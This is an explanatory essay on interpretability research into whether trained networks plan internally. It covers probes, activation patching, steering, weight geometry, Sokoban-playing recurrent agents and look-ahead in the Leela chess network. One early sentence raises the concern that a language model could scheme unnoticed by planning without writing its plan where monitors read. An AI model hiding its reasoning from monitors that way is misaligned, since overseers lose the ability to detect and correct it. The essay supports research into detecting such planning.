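# Evidence of Internal Planning in Trained Networks, and What Weight Geometry Could Add

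## What counts as planning, and how it is looked for

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a procedure someone wrote. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs score well on some task. Networks trained on chess, puzzles, mazes and text often produce moves or sentences that a person would produce by thinking several steps ahead. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have tried to find out how the networks do this.

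A network that appears to plan may work out where different courses of action would lead and choose accordingly, or it may have learned many good reactions, each triggered by some feature of the present situation, that together produce the same moves. The difference matters in situations unlike those in the network's training, where learned reactions may fail and a planning procedure may keep working. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also raises the safety concern that a language model could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text if it plans without writing the plan down.

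### Planning, look-ahead and stored reactions

In a simple example, an agent (a program that chooses actions) stands at a fork in a small grid maze, with the goal four squares to the east. The east corridor heads straight for the goal but hits a wall after two squares. The agent steps into the north corridor, which starts in the wrong direction but bends round and reaches the goal in eight moves.

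*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. It sets three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For example, an agent planning its way through a maze might form an eastern route and a northern one, predict that only the northern route reaches the goal, and step north for that reason.

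A network could also meet only part of this description. Suppose it represents the northern route, including the square where the agent will stand three moves from now, and uses that representation to choose the first step, but never compares that route with the eastern one. This is look-ahead, in which future moves affect the present choice whether or not the network compares alternatives. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report look-ahead along a single line of play. They say that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which one might call search.

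A represented goal is weaker still. A network may encode that the goal lies four squares east without encoding a route, and an agent guided by that alone would walk into the dead end. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work on language models treated evidence that a model represents a goal as evidence that it reasons towards that goal. A stored heuristic needs no representation of the future. Over many mazes, the agent has learned that taking a side turning helps when a wall blocks the corridor ahead, and here it sees such a wall.

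The definition is open to dispute. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually reserved the word "planning" for agents that consult an explicit model of their environment. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and ask only that the agent predict consequences somehow, which they say is close to how classical AI and neuroscience understand the term. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, go further and measure planning by behaviour alone. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. It probably shouldn't if we care only about what the agent can do. But a definition based on behaviour cannot separate the competing explanations of the step north, so the three conditions are better for studying inner workings. They are also harder to apply, because someone has to specify what "evaluating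 a plan" would look like in a large set of numbers.

### Why planning in model-free agents was a surprise

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent has a model that predicts which state follows each action, and it plans by running the model forward. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent has no such model. It tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that were rewarded. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the simplest form, in which the agent keeps the average reward of each action in a look-up table. At a fork in a maze, for example, the table might list 0.8 for north and 0.1 for east. Reading the table takes almost no computation, but the table is inflexible. If someone removes the wall at the end of the east corridor, the agent keeps going north until it happens to try the eastern route.

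Larger agents replace the table with a neural network. In the set-up that Guez and colleagues use, the network outputs a probability π for each action and an estimate v of the total reward still to come. Once the agent has acted and received a total reward g, the algorithm shifts the weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π,

where ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the weights most raises the (log) probability of the chosen action. If north brought more reward than v predicted, the agent becomes more likely to go north in similar positions. If it brought less, north becomes less likely. Nothing in this rule mentions the square that comes next, or rewards the network for predicting it.

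Guez and colleagues found that an agent built from generic components, with no simulator and no search routine, behaved like a planner in several respects. It handled puzzle layouts it had never met, learned from fairly small sets of examples, and solved more puzzles when it had to wait before its first move. One would expect such training to produce something more like a very large lookup table, and they call the success of a purely model-free method in such domains "perhaps surprising".

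The benefit from waiting suggests planning, because an agent that looks up a reaction at the fork should gain nothing by standing still, whereas one that extends a route square by square should. But a behavioural test rules out only the reactive agents its designers thought of, a problem that also arises in psychology. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents on a version of a task designed to distinguish model-based from model-free learning. The agent chooses between action A, which leads to state *a* on 80% of trials and to state *b* on the rest, and action B, which does the reverse. At any time, one state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose the agent picks A, lands in *b* by a rare transition, and gets a reward. An agent with a model should now switch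 to B, because B usually leads to *b*, whereas an agent that only credits the action it took should repeat A.

Experimenters had read the switch as a mark of model-based control. Akam and colleagues then built a model-free agent that treated the place of the last reward as a cue and learned fixed reactions to it, such as "reward in *b*, choose B". Both the standard analysis and an improved one still classified its choices as model-based. The maze test has the same weakness. Opening a wall exposes an agent that relies on a crude lookup table, but an agent trained on a hundred thousand mazes may well have learned a reaction to open corridors too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with identical behaviour may implement radically different computations, which is why researchers look inside them.

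### Reading and changing activations

Researchers mostly look at activations, the values a network computes on a particular input. Suppose the maze network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the grid, as the best-studied chess and puzzle-playing networks do.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some quantity from these activations. To look for a route, a researcher would run the agent through thousands of mazes, record the activations while it is at the fork, and label each square by whether the agent later entered it and from which side. A linear probe then learns a direction *w* for each label and predicts the label with the highest score *w* · *h*, where *h* is the vector of activations for the square. If the probe predicts well on mazes it was not trained on, the activations contain information about where the agent will go.

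One way to read too much into a probe's success is to credit the network with work that the probe did. To guard against this, researchers train the same probe on something that should contain no plan. Bush and colleagues used the raw picture of the board, and Jenner and colleagues used a randomly initialised copy of their network. Barez and colleagues describe another check, which is to shuffle the labels at random and subtract the probe's accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

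The other error, which none of these checks catches, is to assume that the network uses whatever information a probe can find. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far ahead, even though the model does no planning. Information about the future may also be a by-product of information about the present, a possibility that *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises for language models. In the maze, if a network encodes only that it is about to enter the north corridor, a probe can predict several further moves, because the corridor has no other exit.

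A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that divides an image into a grid of patches and counts the objects in it. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activations of such patches didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing the activations did change the answer, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found information that probes could read but most of the models didn't use, this time in language models completing rhyming couplets. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but only one of those models used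 it there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly concludes that probes should supply hypotheses for other methods to test.

Those other methods intervene. Activation patching takes two inputs that differ in some chosen respect, runs the network on both, and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. For the maze, the second input might be the same grid with the eastern wall removed. The researcher runs the original maze, swaps in the other run's activations for a single square at a single layer, lets the computation continue, and records

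effect = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M might be the log odds of stepping north. If patching the square at the end of the east corridor turns the agent east, and patching other squares does nothing, then the choice depends on information held at that square. Much rests on the pair of inputs. A maze that differed everywhere would change every activation and tell the researcher little. Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes to a chess position that altered the strong network's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network, on the reasoning that shallow heuristics would miss them.

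Patching shows that activations at a given place affect the output, but not what they contain. In Huang and Chang's network, copying an object's middle-layer activations from an image of two objects into an image of one changed the answer from 1 to 2. But copying the activations of three objects from an image of four into an image with only one never changed the answer to 4. The patches carried some information about the count, but apparently not the count itself.

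Ablation removes something from a network and measures how much worse the network performs. A researcher can set a component's output to zero, or delete only the direction *w* that a probe found, by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*. If the maze agent then walks into the dead end, it needed what the ablation removed. Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off randomly chosen features of a language model occasionally hurt its performance too, so researchers need to compare an ablation with a random one.

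A lack of damage is no easier to interpret, since the network may hold the same information in a second place. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that matched brackets, where a probe's estimate of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting depth from the main stream of activations did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Interventions inside the attention mechanism, which routes information between positions, indicated that the deleted directions did play a part in the routing, so the unchanged accuracy may not mean that the information was unused.

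Steering, by contrast, adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations to push behaviour a chosen way, as in *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength. If the maze agent acts on such representations, adding the direction for "never enter" to the squares of the north corridor should send it east. Bush and colleagues compared their vectors with random ones of similar length, since any large enough change to the activations will change what a network does. They also found that a high α made steering less successful, which they attributed to activations leaving the range that the network normally produces. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) classed cases where steering produced only nonsense text as "can't say" instead of counting them as planning. Even a clean result shows only that a representation can drive behaviour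 when someone amplifies it, and the network might seldom rely on it otherwise.

Broadly, a probe shows that information is present, and an intervention shows that the network uses it. Together they can support two of the three conditions, that an agent forms plans and that the plans influence it. The third, that the agent evaluates its plans, is harder to test. A maze agent that represents the northern route and acts on it passes every test above, whether or not it ever considered the eastern one. A direct test would have to change the predicted outcome of a route without changing the route, for instance by patching in a representation that the eastern corridor is open, and then check whether the agent switches from the northern route to the eastern one.

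### Weights and the shape of the loss

Once training ends, a network's weights stay fixed, while its activations change with every input. The agent uses the same weights in every maze, but they produce different activations at each fork. Activations therefore show what a network does only on the inputs that have been tested, whereas the weights contain whatever produces its behaviour on all inputs. However, a list of a hundred million weights is nearly impossible to read.

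Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, suggests an indirect way to look for planning. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. Every possible setting of the weights has a loss, so the settings can be pictured as points on the ground in a landscape, with the loss as the height at each point. The landscape has one horizontal direction for each weight, so a network with a hundred million weights has a hundred million horizontal directions. Training moves the weights downhill and stops somewhere low.

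Two points with the same loss can differ in how freely the weights can change without raising it. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, both at zero, and its loss is zero. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², the network is at the bottom of a bowl, and any change to the weights raises the loss. If the loss is *a*² alone, the network is in a trough, and *b* can take any value without affecting the loss. When both weights range between −1 and 1, the loss is below 0.0001 for 1 in 100 settings in the trough, but only about 1 in 13,000 in the bowl. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom as a single number, which is lower where the weights have more room.

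The link between weight geometry and planning is a conjecture. Two networks might both solve every training maze, one with thousands of separate reactions and the other with a single route-finding procedure. Their losses would be equal, but the loss landscape around their weights might differ, because each separate reaction might need its own finely adjusted weights. The difference could also go the other way, since a handful of crude reactions may well be simpler than a route-finder on small mazes.

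If the conjecture holds in some form, weight geometry, the shape of the loss around the trained weights, might help confirm planning that interventions have already located. For example, if ablation shows that one component carries the route, the geometry of that component's weights should differ between mazes with dead ends and open mazes. Weight geometry might also reveal planning earlier in training, if the loss landscape changes shape at some checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) before probes or behaviour show any sign of it.

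Measuring the loss around the weights might also find planning that activation methods miss, because it requires no guess about the form of a plan. A probe needs labels, so it can find only what researchers thought to label. When Bush and colleagues probed their agent for the action it would take in a given number of steps, the probes beat the baseline by only a small margin, while probes for the direction from which the agent would enter each square did far better. Had they tried only the action labels, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. But measuring the loss gives only an unlabeled number, and researchers would still have to show that it has anything to do with planning.

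## Sokoban agents and the strongest case for internal planning

Researchers have run most of the tests just described for the maze agent on a real network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. If it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square, provided the square beyond is free. The agent solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

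The agent can push boxes but cannot pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. Unlike a wrong turn in an ordinary maze, which only adds a few steps, a single bad push can make the level unsolvable, and the mistake may not become apparent until dozens of moves later. One box may also block the only corridor to another, or occupy the only target that another could have reached. An agent that always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will therefore fail often.

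Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle. That result concerns boards of any size, so it doesn't show that small levels require planning. The levels in this research have four boxes and an open area of at most eight squares by eight. But a program generates them at random, hundreds of thousands at a time, and researchers test the agent on levels it has never seen, so it cannot rely on memorised solutions.

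### An agent built from generic parts

Guez and colleagues built an agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network with a memory that it updates at every step, using learned gates to control what it writes and what it lets through. The convolutional version, or ConvLSTM, arranges this memory in a grid that matches the board. It updates every square with the same small block of weights, called a kernel, which takes input only from that square and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore spreads roughly one square per update, apart from a board-wide summary that the network also passes along.

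The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs through the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick", and the three ticks together perform nine layers of computation. Every layer has 32 channels, each storing one number per square. After the third tick, a few ordinary layers turn the final grid into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The memory carries over between moves, so a computation can continue where it left off.

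After a billion steps of training, this agent solved 99% of the test levels. An agent with a built-in simulator solved 84%, and one whose structure copies a textbook planning algorithm solved 56%. But a large image-processing network with no memory between moves solved 96%, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent solves the levels.

Other results were more suggestive of planning. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a version with one layer and one tick did 33.5 points worse. When the agents were trained on four boxes and tested on seven, the larger agent's success rate fell by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. Forcing the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start raised its success on harder levels by about 5%, but an LSTM without the grid-shaped memory did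 not improve. A planner would be expected to show all of these results, but they are still only behavioural evidence.

### Routes written across the board

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for a plan in its memory. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends mostly on the neighbouring squares, so they guessed that the agent would store its plan one square at a time. They defined two concepts, each giving every square one of five labels. The agent approach direction records the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. The box push direction records which way the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't. Both depend on the rest of the episode, so the researchers could assign the labels only after it ended.

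Their main probes were very small. A "1x1" probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and has 160 weights, 32 for each label, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. They therefore used macro F1, a score that counts all five labels equally.

On levels not used to train them, the probes that read the agent's memory did far better at all three layers than probes that read the raw picture of the board. Adding the surrounding 3x3 patch made little difference to the memory probes but helped the picture probes considerably, so the information about a square's future is stored in the memory for that square. The picture of a single square is a weak baseline, because it shows only whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. Still, the comparison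 shows that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the square where the future move will take place.

The labels look like a plan when drawn on the board as arrows. The arrows usually form paths from boxes to targets, and within the agent's first few moves these paths often make up a solution to the whole level. The mistakes are mostly in the agent's own path rather than in the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent mainly plans for the boxes and fills in its own movements afterwards.

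They then held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The probes' scores rose over these ticks. This is good evidence that the plan develops over time, as it would under an iterative search, but it doesn't quite show that the plan gets better. The scores measure agreement with what the agent goes on to do, so they would also rise if the agent gradually settled on a bad route. The case for improvement depends on combining this result with the behavioural finding that agents solve more levels after waiting.

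### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In "agent-shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In "box-shortcut" levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

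The intervention adds a probe's vector to the memory of particular squares. In agent-shortcut levels, it adds the vector for "never" to squares on the short path at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent steps onto it. In box-shortcut levels, it does the same with the vectors for box pushes. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each type had 25 designs, each rotated and reflected to give eight levels, for 200 levels per type. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five sets of vectors.

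| Levels | Layer | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shortcut | 1 | 94.6 (± 0.5) | 33.7 (± 32.7) |
| Agent shortcut | 2 | 90.1 (± 1.9) | 29.8 (± 36.8) |
| Agent shortcut | 3 | 98.8 (± 0.0) | 27.8 (± 37.9) |
| Box shortcut | 1 | 56.2 (± 1.4) | 31.5 (± 13.9) |
| Box shortcut | 2 | 72.7 (± 1.1) | 30.9 (± 25.8) |
| Box shortcut | 3 | 80.6 (± 2.4) | 4.1 (± 5.4) |

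The trained vectors beat the random ones everywhere, but the margin varies. On agent shortcuts, the random results have standard deviations as large as their averages, so some random vectors must have diverted the agent quite often. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along a path can divert an agent from it. The clearest result is for box shortcuts at the third layer, where the trained vectors succeeded four times in five and the random ones hardly ever worked. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan that probes decode also switches to the long route, which suggests that the intervention changes the plan instead of just disrupting the agent's movements.

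The experiment steered the agent towards a worse route, which matters because the agent would have taken the better one anyway. But it did so by changing the plan itself, writing "never" all along the better route. This shows that the plan influences the agent, but not that the agent had weighed the two routes.

### Fifty moves ahead, and pacing to gain time

These levels were simple and handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC(3,3) and tested it on the hardest standard levels, which earlier agents had failed to solve. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a training level is only 30 steps long.

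Their intervention was also finer than adding a whole vector. They made the smallest change to the memory that would raise the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level, and they set its scores for the other directions to zero. This let them try to change any single box move in the middle of a hard level. It worked in 49% of 24,000 attempts. In 82.5% of cases, the box could be turned in at least one of the three other directions.

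The corresponding probe for the agent's own movements did much worse, with success rates of 7% and 21%. These rates are probably lower than the 90% or more in the table because the agent's walking plan matters only while it is not pushing a box. Agent-shortcut levels consist largely of walking, whereas the attempts on hard levels included many moments when the box plan determined the agent's moves.

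In many of the failures with boxes, the agent refused a push that would trap the box against a wall when the box would later need to move away from it. An agent that predicts consequences would do this, but so would one with a simple learned rule against trapping boxes.

To find out why extra time helps, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at levels that the agent solved with six steps of waiting but not without. On those levels, an agent that didn't wait pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting apparently prevents greedy moves that later keep the agent from solving the level.

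The agent had found a way to get this time for itself. It sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step costs a little reward. The researchers call this pacing, and they made a thorough case that most of it is useful to the agent:

- Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete.
- The decoded plan is worse than usual when a loop starts, with an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments, and it then improves by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60.
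- Six forced steps of waiting at the start removed about 75% of early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps of standing still, the agent followed its original course for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of levels.

They also retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time it spent on the two stayed about the same. Training had rewarded the agent for taking time, and the original agent did this by walking in loops.

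The plan-forming part of the network also works, to some extent, on boards larger than any in its training. The final layers accept only a grid of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the memory grid. With the probe, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that exceeded ten squares in both dimensions. Board size explains only part of this low success rate, because the agent also solved only 221 of 486 levels that fit the original size. Those levels came from human-made collections, and the probe was an imperfect substitute for the final layers. The agent solved long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed from 16 onwards, however long it waited.

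### Reading plans from single channels

A probe combines many numbers, and it may include some that merely correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the agent from the 2024 work, 32 in each of three layers, and found that many of them, which they call path channels, directly mark future moves. A high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. Twenty path channels mark box pushes and ten mark agent steps, each in one direction, while another 29 combine several directions.

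Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and the value then moves into the short-term channel.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from one move to the next, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random, so the difference between the two groups does not come from the number of channels. Setting the box channels directly changed the agent's moves in 86% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the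 earlier probe.

Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could examine the kernels, the weights that connect those channels and build the plan. This is an advance on the earlier evidence because the same kernels operate on every board. Reading the weights directly doesn't address whether a planner has a distinctive local learning coefficient.

**Starting points.** The kernels that process the picture respond to boxes, targets and the agent. They activate path channels next to these objects, which starts one path away from a box and another into a target.

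Other kernels, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, lengthen each path by about one square at a time. When the box-right channel is high at one square, a forward kernel raises it at the next square to the right, where the push would leave the box. A backward kernel extends a path from the target towards squares from which a box could arrive. Together, these kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so the agent has learned part of a model of the game despite its model-free training.

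**Turning.** A third group of kernels passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn a corner. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, and a path usually turns only when it cannot continue straight.

**Stopping and pruning.** The network puts negative values into the path channels at walls and other obstacles. The extension kernels carry these values along a path just as they carry positive ones, so a path that runs into a wall weakens from the wall backwards.

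**Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, and the strongest suppresses the rest. The paper calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

The agent channels copy the box channels, shifted to where the agent must stand to push the box. To push a box down, for example, the agent must stand one square above it. A final set of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square and copies it across the whole grid, where the output layers read it. Editing these channels changes the agent's move 99.7% of the time.

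### A small example

Suppose that part of a board looks like this, with a box B, a target T, walls marked # and open floor all around, so that the agent can get behind the box:

```
B  .  .
.  #  .
.  #  T
```

The box can reach the target in four pushes by going right, right, down, down. The route down, down, right, right is the same length, but the wall beside the target blocks the third push.

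The real network has many overlapping channels, so this example uses made-up numbers and simplified rules. A value keeps 0.8 of its strength when it moves straight ahead and 0.4 when it turns. Values spread forwards from the box and backwards from the target or the wall.

On the box's square, both "right" and "down" start at 1. The square above the target gets a 1 for "down", because pushing the box down from there would put it on the target. The wall square to the left of the target gets −1 for "right". Each route then receives values from both ends. In the table, the first number in each sum comes from the box and the second from the far end of the route.

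| Route | First push | Second push | Third push | Fourth push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, down, down | 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 | 0.8 + 0.32 = 1.12 | 0.32 + 0.8 = 1.12 | 0.26 + 1 = 1.26 |
| Down, down, right, right | 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 | 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 | 0.32 − 0.8 = −0.48 | 0.26 − 1 = −0.74 |

The two routes look identical from the box alone. The target strengthens the "right" route and the wall weakens the "down" route, until their channels reach 1.26 and 0.74 on the box's square. The two channels inhibit each other, so the gap widens with each tick and soon only "right" remains. The agent then walks round to the left side of the box and pushes.

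Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same sequence in the real network, on a larger board. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the weights favour straight lines, then turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall to the junction, and the path continued along the other branch until it met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan went through the wall.

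They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

The mechanism also explains the failure on long zigzags. Values fade as a path gets longer, and training on small boards never required them to propagate far. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide instead of 15, though larger factors could make the plan chaotic. This account of the mechanism is probably correct in outline, since researchers could use it to repair a fault by changing the right weights.

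### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The evidence that this agent forms plans is about as strong as such evidence gets. Two groups decoded sequences of future moves from separately trained networks, and one group also found the channels that store the moves and the kernels that extend them. The evidence that the plans influence the agent is nearly as strong, because several kinds of intervention changed its moves as intended, both on handmade levels and on hard levels.

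Evaluation has the weakest support of the three conditions. Bush and colleagues support it mainly with examples from levels they designed, five for each pattern. In one, the agent first plans to push a box down a short corridor. The box would fit, but it would keep the agent from reaching the area where it needs to stand for the next push, and would cut off another box. Within a few ticks, the agent changes its plan to a longer route. In other examples, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects the one that has an alternative.

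They also changed levels while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent found another in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept to its original plan. They conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. If so, it would repair broken plans more reliably than it improves working ones. The examples are persuasive, but nobody has counted how often the agent behaves this way on ordinary levels.

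In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not perform search, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They saw the agent revise plans but found no sign that it held several at once, and they tried and failed to find a representation of each plan's value. The agent also did not need more waiting time on levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions.

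The later work changes part of this picture by showing that the agent represents alternatives together and has a way to choose between them. When two routes are equally good, both appear in the path channels at the same time, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. Cutting the connections between the two directions' channels left both routes active. Taufeeque and colleagues now liken the values in the path channels to an estimate of how good each push would be.

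Those values measure something fairly crude, though. In one test, the researchers started the agent with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 pushes long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It seems to prefer whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect sooner, so this preference usually leads to the right choice, but nothing in the path channels represents length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward.

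Whether this counts as evaluating a plan by its consequences depends on how strictly one defines "evaluating". The network predicts where each push would leave a box, and a prediction that the box would hit a wall counts against the route. Forcing the wall's value to be positive comes close to the direct test of evaluation, because it changes the predicted outcome of a route and the plan changes in response. Under a loose definition, then, the agent meets the second condition when it comes to whether a route is open. There is much less evidence that it evaluates how good the resulting position would be. Negative values at walls also do not obviously explain the corridor example, where the box's path was clear and the problem was where the agent could stand afterwards.

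Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as a proven case of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They note that the agent's goal, unlike its reward, does not penalise longer routes, and they treat this difference as harmless. The planning process they describe is real, but calling its values a goal seems premature because those values mostly record whether a route connects.

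They acknowledge that their account of the network is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They cannot explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another and back, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can change which plan it follows, and they could not find out why. However, an automatic version of their method found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not unique to one training run.

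However, all five networks share an architecture unusually well suited to this kind of plan. The memory has the same layout as the board, and a kernel that shifts values by one square can represent a push almost directly. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without a recurrent memory, and preliminary probing results from a DRC agent on a simplified Pac-Man, but both networks also process a grid square by square. A network that stored its plans in a less convenient form might plan just as well, and its plans might be much harder to detect.

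## Look-ahead in a chess network, and positions where it is overridden

The chess network Leela passes a position through its layers once and then outputs a move. Unlike the Sokoban agents, it has no repeated ticks and no memory between moves, so any look-ahead has to happen within that single pass.

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. Because this search looks ahead by design, Jenner and colleagues switched it off and studied only the policy network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. Without search, a bot using a slightly smaller version of the network still reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far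 above most amateurs.

Leela's developers trained the network to predict which moves the tree search would favour, so in one forward pass it has to approximate the result of a long calculation. Looking ahead could help it do this, but a large enough store of patterns might also work.

Leela is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and keeps a separate set of activations for each. Leela does the same for each of the 64 squares. It has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other, for a total of 4,096 weights per head. These attention weights are activations that change with the board position, unlike the weights fixed in training. At the end, the network scores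 each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

### A knight sacrifice and the rook move behind it

In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture pulls the pawn off the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so this line has three moves, the first two to g6 and the third to h4. A player who saw only the first two would reject the sacrifice because it loses a knight. The sacrifice works because of the rook's move to h4, an empty square that neither of the first two moves touches.

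They wanted many positions like this one, where simple rules of thumb would probably fail. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and filtered them using a much weaker chess network, which has 390,000 weights to Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each winning move a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave it at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

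For activation patching, each puzzle needed a second board with one small but decisive difference. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept candidates that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's rating of that move, then chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. They then patched one square and one layer at a time.

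Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. In early layers, the altered square mattered most, since the two boards differed nowhere else. In late layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network's output takes the move's score from that square. In between, the landing square of the third move became important. At layer 10, patching it reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

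They also found a route by which this information could reach the decision. When they patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, which would be from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle. Setting this one weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights per position, so such a large effect from one weight is hard to explain unless the network uses the information it carries. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so any look-ahead there must also use other routes.

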